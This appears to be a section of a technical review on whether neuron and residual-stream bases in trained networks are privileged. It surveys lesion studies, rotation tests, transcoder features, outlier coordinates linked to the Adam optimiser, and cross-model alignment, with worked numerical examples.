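The theory does not determine how the units of a trained network compare with other directions in the same layer. Researchers can test this by experiment, but the result depends on which other directions they choose. Early studies of image classifiers compared units with random directions. Recent studies of language models mostly compare them with directions that a second network has learned.

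### Reading units in image classifiers

Researchers often study what a unit responds to by collecting the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did this for a classifier of handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an early deep classifier of photographs. They then did the same for random directions, choosing the held-out images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with a random vector. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. They concluded that meaning is in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

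Szegedy and colleagues judged the similarity by eye and looked only at the top images, which can make a direction that responds to several features seem to respond to only one. Suppose unit 1 activates up to 10 on dogs, unit 2 activates up to 10 on wheels, and neither responds to anything else. Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the strongest dog image scores 8 and the strongest wheel image scores 6. If enough dog images score above 6, every top image shows a dog, although the direction also responds to wheels. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis did not explain behaviour on the rest of the inputs.

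*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored each unit over a whole dataset. The images came with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures and objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that its activation exceeded at 0.5% of image positions, then compared the regions above the threshold with the regions labelled with a given concept. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the area of their union. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This standard is lenient, because two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share eight pixels.

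"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" examined the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and counted the different concepts that had a detector. A random rotation of the layer's activations reduced this count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. The network's accuracy could not change, because the next step can undo the rotation exactly.

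*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. The number of detectors fell in both networks. The paper also offers an explanation for the earlier result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a random direction looked very consistent, but the direction scored lower than the best unit over the whole dataset.

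The same study froze AlexNet up to its last pooling layer and retrained the layers above, once with a random rotation between the two parts and once without. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, the later layers could not recover, but that rotation came before ReLU rather than after it.

A random direction in a layer of 256 units mixes nearly all of them. The rotation test therefore shows that single units are easier to interpret than mixtures of nearly all the units, at least for the concepts on the list. Directions that combine three or four units might be easier to interpret than single units. The test also involves no lesions, so it doesn't show whether a detector has much effect on the network's output.

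### Lesioning units and random directions

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to the network. They measured class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_other)/(μ_max + μ_other)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_other is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then zero-ablated each unit and measured the increase in the loss on test images.

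More selective units were not more important. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small digit classifier and −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers; in later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective units could be misleading.

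To test random directions, they added noise to all units at once and found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. This compares networks with each other, so it does not show whether removing a random direction from one network does more or less harm than removing a unit.

They also considered dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. They suggested that a network could become robust to dropout by copying the information in one direction to several others, but would make only as many copies as this required. Consistent with this, networks trained with dropout on shuffled labels tolerated lesions up to roughly the fraction of units that dropout had removed during training, beyond which their accuracy fell quickly. If training does produce such copies, it splits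 a unit into several, so lesioning any one of them looks harmless.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides a unit's effect on individual classes. They lesioned a unit that responds to beds in an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, lesioning that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Lesioning a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

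Lesioning more selective units did more damage to the class most affected, but less damage overall. The two studies' measurements are therefore consistent, but the studies differ in which measure of importance they use. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's responses to images, which class lesioning it would harm most. The classifier was right about 39% of the time on the units of two other AlexNets, so a unit's responses do give information about the effect of lesioning it.

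With 365 classes and only 200 test images in each, the worst-affected class will lose some accuracy by chance. Comparing units with random directions controls for this, because the same chance effect applies to both. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations randomly, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. In both AlexNet and the newer ResNet18, lesioning a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than lesioning a random direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was very small.

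This experiment is the most direct test of whether lesioning a unit differs from lesioning an arbitrary direction. On average, the two kinds of lesion remove the same amount of activity, because a rotation preserves the total mean square of the activations. But this total may be spread less evenly over units than over random directions, so a few very active units could account for some of the largest class losses. Removing a random direction from ReLU activations can also make some of them negative, which never happens in the intact network. Any extra damage from these negative values would make random directions look more important, so it cannot explain why units appear more important.

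Training also affects how informative unit lesions are. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer, lesions there did much less damage to individual classes, fewer units matched a concept, and accuracy was 2% lower. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations during training, also reduced the class-specific effects of lesions but left accuracy about the same. Lesions can therefore give much clearer results in one network than in another that performs the task almost equally well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes the dissection method as relying on interpretable units emerging in training.

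Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, found that a unit's activity, its selectivity and the effect of lesioning it are each insufficient on their own to establish its importance. When they removed random halves of a layer from a digit classifier, accuracy fell most on the digit 7 and least on the digit 3. This may mean that the network uses more of its capacity for 7, or represents 3 more redundantly. They compared units only with other units, so their results do not show whether the effects of lesions depend on the choice of basis.

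### Neurons and learned directions in language models

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have looked for better directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Comparing neurons with the entries in these dictionaries, called features, is a harder test than comparing them with random directions, because training has selected the features to describe the activations well.

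In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features on subject–verb agreement. The language model Llama 3.1 8B reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to prefer "are" to "is". They measured performance by the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. For each kind of unit or feature, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank them by their estimated effect on this difference. They kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit, meaning the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

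The test consists of two large lesions. The first mean-ablates everything outside the circuit and measures faithfulness. The second mean-ablates the circuit itself and measures completeness. Both measures give the remaining score difference on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with every candidate ablated. For example, if the intact difference is 4 and the fully ablated difference is 0, a circuit that gives 3.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If lesioning the circuit leaves a difference of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1, a completeness near 0 and few members.

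Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used those output coordinates, which are units but not neurons, to represent the "neuron" side. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than sparse-autoencoder features until Arora and colleagues changed the ranking method. The new method, RelP, estimates each neuron's effect after replacing the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations, but the final test still uses the original model. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap in circuit size between neurons and features closed.

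Arora and colleagues attribute the 100-fold difference to the activation function, which gives the neurons an architecturally privileged basis. But the comparison changes more than the basis, because a block's output is a different vector from its neuron activations. Rotating the neuron activations and repeating the search would isolate the effect of the basis. The circuit sizes also count a neuron separately at each word position, and the four sets of test sentences follow simple templates.

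In a second experiment, they asked a related model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with a large estimated effect, they selected 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In a test of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital.

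### Transcoder features that match neurons

Learned directions may perform well partly because many of them resemble those of single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Each transcoder feature reads from one direction in the block's input and writes to one direction in its output. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if both directions had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 to those of a single neuron. Random directions in spaces of this size have a similarity near 0.

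In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features were only 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest, but they made up 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations. They were rare in early layers. Neuron features also accounted for most of the transcoders' accuracy in matching the block's response to small changes in its input. On a measure of this match, a whole transcoder scored about 0.3, its neuron features alone scored about the same, and its remaining features scored about 0.05.

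Neuron features were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. Many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions in one of the two training setups.

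These results are evidence for the neurons' axes that the rotation tests could not provide, because a transcoder learns only from the block's inputs and outputs. Its training data does not identify the neurons, yet the transcoder finds many of their directions. The agreement depends on the starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the features at neuron directions, the share with an input-side similarity above 0.5 rose from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Dictionaries with different axes can therefore fit the same block equally well.

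Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Three neurons with several meanings were active on the Russian word for "red", and transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons separated out the colour. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but harder to interpret over their full range. Szegedy and colleagues also looked only at the strongest activations when they compared top images.

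The definition of a neuron feature also depends on the scale of the weights. The models use gated neurons with activation σ(g·x)(u·x), and Shabalin and Piotrowski take the neuron's input directions to be u + g and u − g. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 does not change the function the network computes, but it turns u + g into 10u + g. If u and g are perpendicular and equally long, the new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.77 to the old one. Scaling u and g to length one before adding them would remove this dependence.

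### Whether the same neurons recur across examples

A few neurons may control a behaviour on average even if different neurons matter for different inputs. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks and five language models, for components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and for individual neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components or neurons with the largest estimated effects. They defined the task's circuit as the components or neurons selected for at least half of the examples, and reuse as the average share of an example's selection that belongs to this circuit.

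| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in a model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse, ranking by EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, ranking by RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Overlap of the two methods' circuits for one task (Jaccard index) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Components recurred far more often than neurons, but mostly because the same feed-forward blocks appeared for every task. With EAP-IG, another method of estimating effects from gradients, zero-ablating a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another's.

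A small set of neurons shared across examples, plus a large set that changes between them, would explain both the low reuse of neurons and the small circuits found by Arora and colleagues. Ten percent of all neurons is 23,000 to 35,000 per example, and most of these probably contribute very little. A reuse of 3.9% still leaves roughly 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons. Ablating these did much more damage than ablating random neurons, and the difference was larger than the corresponding difference for components.

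The poor agreement between the two ranking methods is a more serious problem. For the same task, the neuron circuits found by the two methods had a Jaccard index of only 0.16, so which neurons count as "the neurons for addition" depends on the method used. Li and Subramani used random sets of neurons or components as their control, which tests whether the selection matters but not whether neurons are better than other directions in the same layer.

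### Splitting a neuron's weights into several directions

A neuron may combine several concepts even though the activation function applies to each neuron separately. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that separates these concepts using only the model's weights. Each neuron has incoming and outgoing weight vectors in the space of the residual stream. Multiplying one of these vectors by the matrix that produces the model's final token scores gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest do not, the distribution has high kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons known to represent a single concept tend to have high kurtosis.

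ROTATE searches for a direction v that has high kurtosis and is still similar to w, a neuron's weight vector. It then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. The resulting directions are called vocabulary channels. The rotations act on a copy of the weight vector, so they do not change the network's basis.

Avrahamy and colleagues checked the channels by having a language model describe each one and write sentences that should or should not activate the neuron. In 100 random neurons from each of four layers, 46% to 71% of channels passed this test, depending on the layer. Directions from sparse autoencoders scored 33% to 49%, and a random baseline scored 17% to 25%. They also removed the component along a single channel from a neuron's weight vector, which suppressed the neuron's response to some inputs while preserving its response to others. Zero-ablating the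 whole neuron removes all its channels at once, so the damage may reflect several unrelated concepts.

### Good axes and invariant lesions

Most of this evidence favours neurons over random directions, and in some tests neurons do as well as learned directions. The advantage over random directions means that the results of lesions change when the axes rotate, so neuron lesions are still subject to the problem of equivalent networks. If lesions gave the same results in every basis, Zhou and colleagues would have found no difference between units and random directions.

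Bau and colleagues in effect built a second version of AlexNet that rotates one layer's activations and then undoes the rotation, so it computes the same function as the original. Only the original has many interpretable units in that layer. Those units therefore result from the parameters that training produced, and computing the function does not require them.

Even if one excludes such a rotation because it needs an extra linear step, neurons can still be split. Suppose each of the 200 neurons that control subject–verb agreement in Llama were replaced by ten copies with outgoing weights a tenth as large. The model's output would be the same, but the circuit would have 2,000 neurons. Each copy would have a tenth of the original's estimated effect, so it could rank below neurons that the original ranked above.

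The block's inputs and outputs would not change either, so a transcoder trained on them from the same starting weights would learn the same features. A feature that used to match one neuron would now match ten.

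## Coordinates of the transformer's residual stream

The residual stream has no activation function acting along each coordinate, as a feed-forward layer does for each neuron. The surrounding weights can be adjusted to compensate for any rotation of the stream, so nothing in the architecture distinguishes coordinate 5 from a mixture of coordinates 5 and 9. Yet in trained language models, a few coordinates hold values far larger than the rest, and they are the same coordinates on every text. Rotating the stream removes these outliers without changing what the model computes.

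### Rotating a language model step by step

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that the rotation leaves a transformer's output unchanged, and they apply it to public language models. They first fold the normalisation gains into the matrices that read from the stream. If the model uses LayerNorm, they also fold its subtraction of the average into the matrices that write to the stream, by multiplying each of these by I − 11ᵀ/D, where 1 is the all-ones vector and D is the number of coordinates in the stream. They then apply the rotation R, so each writing matrix W becomes RW and each reading matrix W becomes WRᵀ.

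Tracing one token through the model confirms the result. Where the old stream held x, the new one holds Rx, which RMSNorm turns into R·RMSNorm(x). The next reading matrix gives WRᵀR·RMSNorm(x) = W·RMSNorm(x), as before, so all the attention weights and neuron activations inside the block stay the same. If the block used to add u to the stream, it now adds Ru, and the stream becomes Rx + Ru = R(x + u). The same reasoning applies to every later block, and the last reading matrix undoes the rotation.

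SliceGPT uses this freedom to choose a basis to make a model smaller. It finds axes by principal component analysis, which sorts directions by their share of the activations' mean square, and deletes the coordinates with the smallest shares. Each deletion is a permanent zero ablation. The best axes differ from block to block, so SliceGPT gives each block its own rotation and adds a small matrix to each skip connection to convert between them.

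Deleting 30% of the coordinates did modest damage. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next token, from 3.32 to 5.05 in Llama 2 70B, from 9.33 to 9.85 in OPT 66B, and from 5.47 to 8.12 in the smaller Llama 2 7B.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates models to make quantisation easier. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, and 4 bits allow only 16 values. If one coordinate is very large, those values must span a wide range, and many small coordinates round to zero. Suppose a residual stream with four coordinates holds x = (20, 1, −1, 2), and R is half the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Then Rx = (11, 8, 10, 11), which has the same length as x but no outlier.

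Rounding each vector's entries to the nearest of 15 evenly spaced values between plus and minus its largest entry changes the original to (20, 0, 0, 2.86) and the rotated vector to (11, 7.86, 9.43, 11). Rotating the latter back gives (19.64, 0.79, −0.79, 2.36). The squared error is 2.73 without the rotation and 0.35 with it. Rounding makes the two previously equivalent models differ because, like a unit lesion, it treats each coordinate separately.

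QuaRot uses larger matrices of this kind, called Hadamard matrices, with random signs. Ashkboos and colleagues quantised the weights, activations and stored keys and values of Llama 2 70B to 4 bits, and perplexity rose by at most 0.47. They also rotated the feed-forward activations and the keys. As expected from the activation function and the rotary embeddings, the weights could not absorb those rotations completely, so the model has to compute part of them each time it runs.

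*DFRot* (2024) places QuaRot in a series of methods. The earlier QuIP rotated weight matrices with random orthogonal matrices, and the later SpinQuant and OSTQuant train the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

### Outlier coordinates and kurtosis

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why the large values line up with coordinates. If a model's features pointed in directions unrelated to its axes, a large feature would contribute only about 1/√D of its size to each of the D coordinates. But Tim Dettmers had reported single coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had an absolute value above 6 on at least one token in a batch of about 131,000.

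They measured the pattern with kurtosis. For one token, treat the coordinates xⱼ as a sample with average m, and compute

kurtosis = average of (xⱼ − m)⁴ ÷ [average of (xⱼ − m)²]²

A large Gaussian sample has a kurtosis of about 3. The coordinates of a vector pointing in a random direction do too, because such a vector can be made by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result. A sum of features in random directions should also have a kurtosis of about 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to them.

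High kurtosis shows that the axes are privileged in the statistical sense used earlier. Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 would not prove the axes are unprivileged, because the features themselves might have Gaussian activations.

LayerNorm was a possible cause of the heavy-tailed activations. It depends slightly on the axes, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and has a separate gain for each one. But a model trained with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole vector performed as well as the original, and its activations were if anything more heavy-tailed.

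Another possible cause was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated their trained model, its loss changed far less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read and write. Both learned as well as an ordinary model, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. With the shared rotation, however, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in, while with separate rotations only slight tails remained. The outliers thus follow the coordinates of the weights that read from and write to the stream,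 and they become large only when many blocks share those coordinates.

### The role of the Adam optimiser

This left Adam, the usual method for training transformers, as the most likely cause, though Elhage and colleagues called their conclusion provisional. For each weight separately, Adam divides the running average of the gradient by the square root of the running average of the squared gradient, so its steps depend on the coordinates.

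For example, suppose the gradient with respect to two weights is (3, 1). Ignoring the sign and size of the step, plain gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1). Adam's first step is the same size for every weight, so it moves them along (1, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees, as in the first section, changes the gradient's coordinates to (2.83, −1.41). Gradient descent moves along this vector, which is still (3, 1) in the old coordinates. Adam moves along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the old coordinates. Two equivalent networks trained on the same data therefore remain equivalent under gradient descent but can stop being equivalent under Adam.

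This shows that Adam can treat the axes differently from other directions, but not that it produces outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does by training versions of GPT-2 with different optimisers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). RMSProp, like Adam, scales each weight's step separately, but SGD does not. *S2D* (2026) cites another comparison, in which kurtosis rose by more than 100 under Adam and stayed much lower under SGD.

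The SGD model of Kaul and colleagues learned more slowly and ended with the highest perplexity, so it might have lacked outliers only because it had learned less. To address this objection, they built OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients with orthogonal matrices and keeps Adam's running averages in the rotated coordinates. Combined with a change to the attention weights, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. The attention change does not explain the result, because outliers persisted when they used that change alone.

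It remains unclear why Adam makes a few coordinates so large. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models were those acting on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given these weights unusually large updates.

*S2D* concludes that the outliers are not functionally necessary, which is true in the sense that one can train an equally good model without them. But a model trained with outliers might stop working if someone deleted them, because its other weights have adapted to their presence, and only a lesion can test whether it would.

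### Lesioning an outlier in two equivalent models

Kaul and colleagues describe the stream with a simplified vector that can also be used to calculate the effect of a lesion. Every coordinate holds Gaussian noise with variance 1, and one coordinate also holds a large value α. With D = 4,096 coordinates and α = 64, the squared length is about α² + D = 8,192, and half of it is in that one coordinate. Rotating this vector randomly gives the second model.

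| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate | about 64 | about 5 |
| Kurtosis | about 1,000 | about 3 |
| Share of squared length lost by zeroing the largest coordinate | 1/2 | about 1/300 |
| Share lost by zeroing an average coordinate other than the outlier | about 1/8,000 | about 1/4,000 |

Zeroing the outlier in the original model removes whatever later blocks read from that coordinate, as the general lesion formula describes. It also shortens the vector, so the next RMSNorm scales up all the other coordinates by an extra factor of √(1 + α²/D), which is about 1.41 here and would be about 10 if α were 640. Later blocks may therefore receive values well outside the range on which they were trained.

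No coordinate of the rotated model has this effect. Each holds only a small share of the outlier, typically about 64/√4,096 = 1. Zeroing an average one lowers the outlier, as measured in the original model's coordinates, from 64 to about 63.98. The rotated model relies on the outlier's direction as much as the original does, and removing the component along that direction would do the same damage, but the direction has a component in all 4,096 of the rotated coordinates. A researcher who lesioned the original might report that the model depends heavily on one coordinate, while another who lesioned the rotated copy might report that no coordinate matters much.

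The result also depends on the replacement value. If an outlier stays between 63 and 65 on every token, zero ablation changes it by about 64 and mean ablation by at most 2. Most of the damage from zeroing would then be what Li and Janson call spoofing, because the coordinate carries little information about the input. Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates represent nothing meaningful in the text. They also found that the most extreme values occur at the first token, so an average over all positions could be far from the actual value there. Averaging at each position separately would avoid this.

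These calculations use a simplified vector, and real models may differ from it. Elhage and colleagues rotated their models but did not lesion individual coordinates. The closest measurement comes from a remark in *SliceGPT*. Ashkboos and colleagues first tried removing the smallest-norm rows or columns of the weight matrices without a rotation. Perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few deletions, whereas deleting 30% of the rotated coordinates had a far milder effect.

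The two methods use different criteria to choose what to delete, as well as different bases, so the remark does not isolate the effect of the basis. One method uses weights and the other uses activations, and a coordinate with small weights can still matter if its activation is very large. The remark also does not identify the deleted coordinates as outliers. A direct test would zero each coordinate of one layer in turn, repeat this after several random rotations, and compare the spread of the resulting losses. If the simplified vector is a good guide, the extreme losses would be more informative than the averages, since nearly all the coordinates of the original model would look unimportant too.

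Quantisation results do not settle whether outliers carry information either. Kaul and colleagues report that a basic method of rounding weights to 4 bits raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 7.7 to over 191,000, but raised that of their own largest model, trained without outliers, only from 13.3 to 13.6. Large values do harm in quantisation mainly because they leave too little precision for the others, which can happen even if the large values carry no information.

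### Whether separate models share their coordinates

McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separately trained models do not learn the same residual stream coordinates in a different order, although one might expect them to if Adam favours the stream's axes. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its largest models have about 70 million parameters.

McCann compared nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random seeds. For each pair, McCann ran the same text through both models and computed the rotation that brought one model's residual stream activations closest to the other's. To test the rotation, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model and used it to reconstruct another's activations. The autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance with the rotation, but without it the reconstructions were worse at most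 internal layers than always guessing the average activation.

The fitted rotations R looked random. The distance between R and the identity matrix averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions should give about √(2 × 512) = 32. The eigenvalues of R also had the distribution expected of a random rotation.

These two tests alone cannot rule out a reordering of the coordinates. The squared distance from R to the identity is 2D − 2·trace(R), so with D = 512, any rotation with trace zero is at a distance of 32. A permutation that moves all 512 coordinates around a single cycle has trace zero and evenly spread eigenvalues, so it would pass both tests. McCann therefore measured the distance from R to the best-matching permutation. It was 29.6, whereas a pure reordering would give 0. McCann attributes the small drop from 32 to the search for the best match.

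This is good evidence that most coordinates do not correspond one to one, but a few outliers still could. If a single axis out of 512 matched exactly, the distance would fall by only about 0.03, which is no more than its reported variation between pairs. McCann also subtracted each coordinate's average before fitting R, so an outlier with the same value on every token would not affect the fit. Each model could have a few special coordinates and an arbitrary arrangement of the rest. Its axes would then be privileged in the statistical sense without being convergent. McCann's tests could also miss the small advantage of the original axes that de Varda and colleagues found in 12 language models, because they summarise the whole rotation in a few numbers.

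Rotation accounts for much of the difference between the models, but not all of it. Even after the rotation, the activations of individual autoencoder features in two Pythia models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. McCann's claim that the models compute the same function up to a rotation is therefore too strong.

McCann also tested whether lesion effects in one model predict those in another, using a 104,000-parameter toy transformer that checks whether brackets match. Four retrained copies shared the first model's input and output weights. After aligning each copy with the first model, McCann mean-ablated ten components in both, and the effects correlated at 0.52 to 0.69. In three of the four pairs, the models' outputs were nearly identical.

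A rotation of the stream cannot explain why these correlations are below 1. If a component adds u to one model's stream and Ru to the other's, mean ablation replaces each vector with its average. The two averages are also related by R, so the ablation does the same damage to both models. Either the models distribute the task differently among their components, or the alignment matched some components wrongly. With only ten components, each correlation also has a wide margin of error.

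### Reading the signs of individual coordinates

*Bag of Dims*, a paper by Nalagatla from Amazon, appears to contradict McCann. It argues that the ordinary coordinates of the stream already form a usable set of features, and that the sign of each coordinate carries the content while its size indicates confidence.

For each of 175 categories, such as animals or colours, Nalagatla took 50 example tokens and found the coordinates whose signs best separated them from the rest of the vocabulary. A new token's score is the fraction of these coordinates that have the expected sign. Nalagatla tested the method on four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. A random member of a category scored higher than a random token outside it about 98% of the time, compared with about 80% for the best single coordinate. In one of the models, a trained classifier improved on this score's accuracy by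 less than 2 percentage points.

Nalagatla also changed the signs while the models were running. Reversing all of a category's chosen coordinates near the output usually lowered the scores of its tokens by 5 to 24 points. Reversing random coordinates had much less effect, but these may also have been smaller, so reversing them may have changed the stream less. As a better control, Nalagatla reversed another category's coordinates, except any that the two categories shared, and this barely affected the target category. Reversing a single coordinate had no effect. The effect appeared only when 200 to 500 coordinates were reversed together, so lesioning units one at a time could miss a pattern the model relies on.

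The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. Nalagatla reads coordinates within one model and does not test whether another training run would use the same ones. Even within one model, the coordinates chosen for a category at distant layers overlapped only about as much as expected by chance. McCann compares models, without examining how readable each one's coordinates are.

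Being able to read a token's category from the signs of its coordinates is not evidence of a privileged basis either. Two vectors separated by an angle θ have opposite signs on an average fraction θ/180° of randomly chosen axes. On average, their signs match on two thirds of the axes at 60° and on half at 90°. One of Nalagatla's models has 2,560 coordinates, which is enough to estimate the angle quite precisely by counting matching signs. If the tokens of a category point in similar directions, a classifier based on signs should therefore also work well in a random basis.

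Nalagatla compared trained models with untrained ones, in which the categories were mostly undetectable. This comparison shows that the patterns come from training, but it does not compare the axes with other directions. Nalagatla claims only that the standard basis is sufficient, not that it is unique or the best one. One could test whether it is better than a random basis by rotating the stored activations, choosing the coordinates again and repeating the classification, without running the model again.

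## Whether a unit lesion says anything about the computation

The examples of equivalent networks with different lesion effects suggest a general argument against unit lesions:

1. Two networks compute the same function.
2. Lesioning their units gives different results.
3. So the function does not determine the results.
4. A finding about the computation must hold in every network that performs it.
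5. So the results of unit lesions are not findings about the computation.

Steps 1 to 3 hold. The linear network that copies two inputs has a separate unit for each output in one basis but not in another, and splitting a ReLU neuron changes the effects of lesions without changing the function. Step 5 follows from premise 4 only if networks that compute the same function also perform the same computation, so the dispute is over premise 4 and what "the computation" means in it.

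Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a position close to premise 4. They call parameters and activations an "obfuscated view" of what a network computes, because many different parameters implement the same function. For example, the network y = w₂w₁x has two parameters, but only their product affects the output, so it effectively has one. They look for descriptions of a network that stay the same under all parameter changes that preserve its function, and conjecture that a complete description of this kind would need only as many parameters as the network effectively has. Their claim is weaker than premise 4 because they argue that invariant descriptions are likely to be easier to interpret, not that other observations are uninformative.

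Bushnaq and colleagues also want to treat two networks as the same if their functions differ only by noise. For instance, some transformers trained on modular addition improve when researchers ablate certain parts. If two of these transformers behave identically after ablation, the group would count them as implementing the same function before it. Without some such tolerance, premise 1 would almost never hold for separately trained networks. Bushnaq and colleagues say that how much difference to tolerate is an open problem.

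### Functions and algorithms

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. If "the computation" means the function, premise 4 is true, but the conclusion is modest, because researchers can already learn the function from the network's inputs and outputs. They usually lesion units to learn about the algorithm or the implementation, and networks with the same function can differ in both.

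In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that differ in this way. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list and check the result, and two detect duplicates by counting. They wrote a transformer by hand for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of each transformer, all with at least 96% accuracy.

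They tested whether hidden activations reveal which networks share an algorithm. They made a variant of each network by changing components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then compared networks in pairs, checking whether each network's activations were closer to its own variant's than to the other network's, ignoring any difference that a linear transformation could remove. The score is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if it is closer only half the time. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. Two networks can therefore agree on nearly every answer while computing it quite differently, and a lesion that affects only the sorting networks could reveal a real difference.

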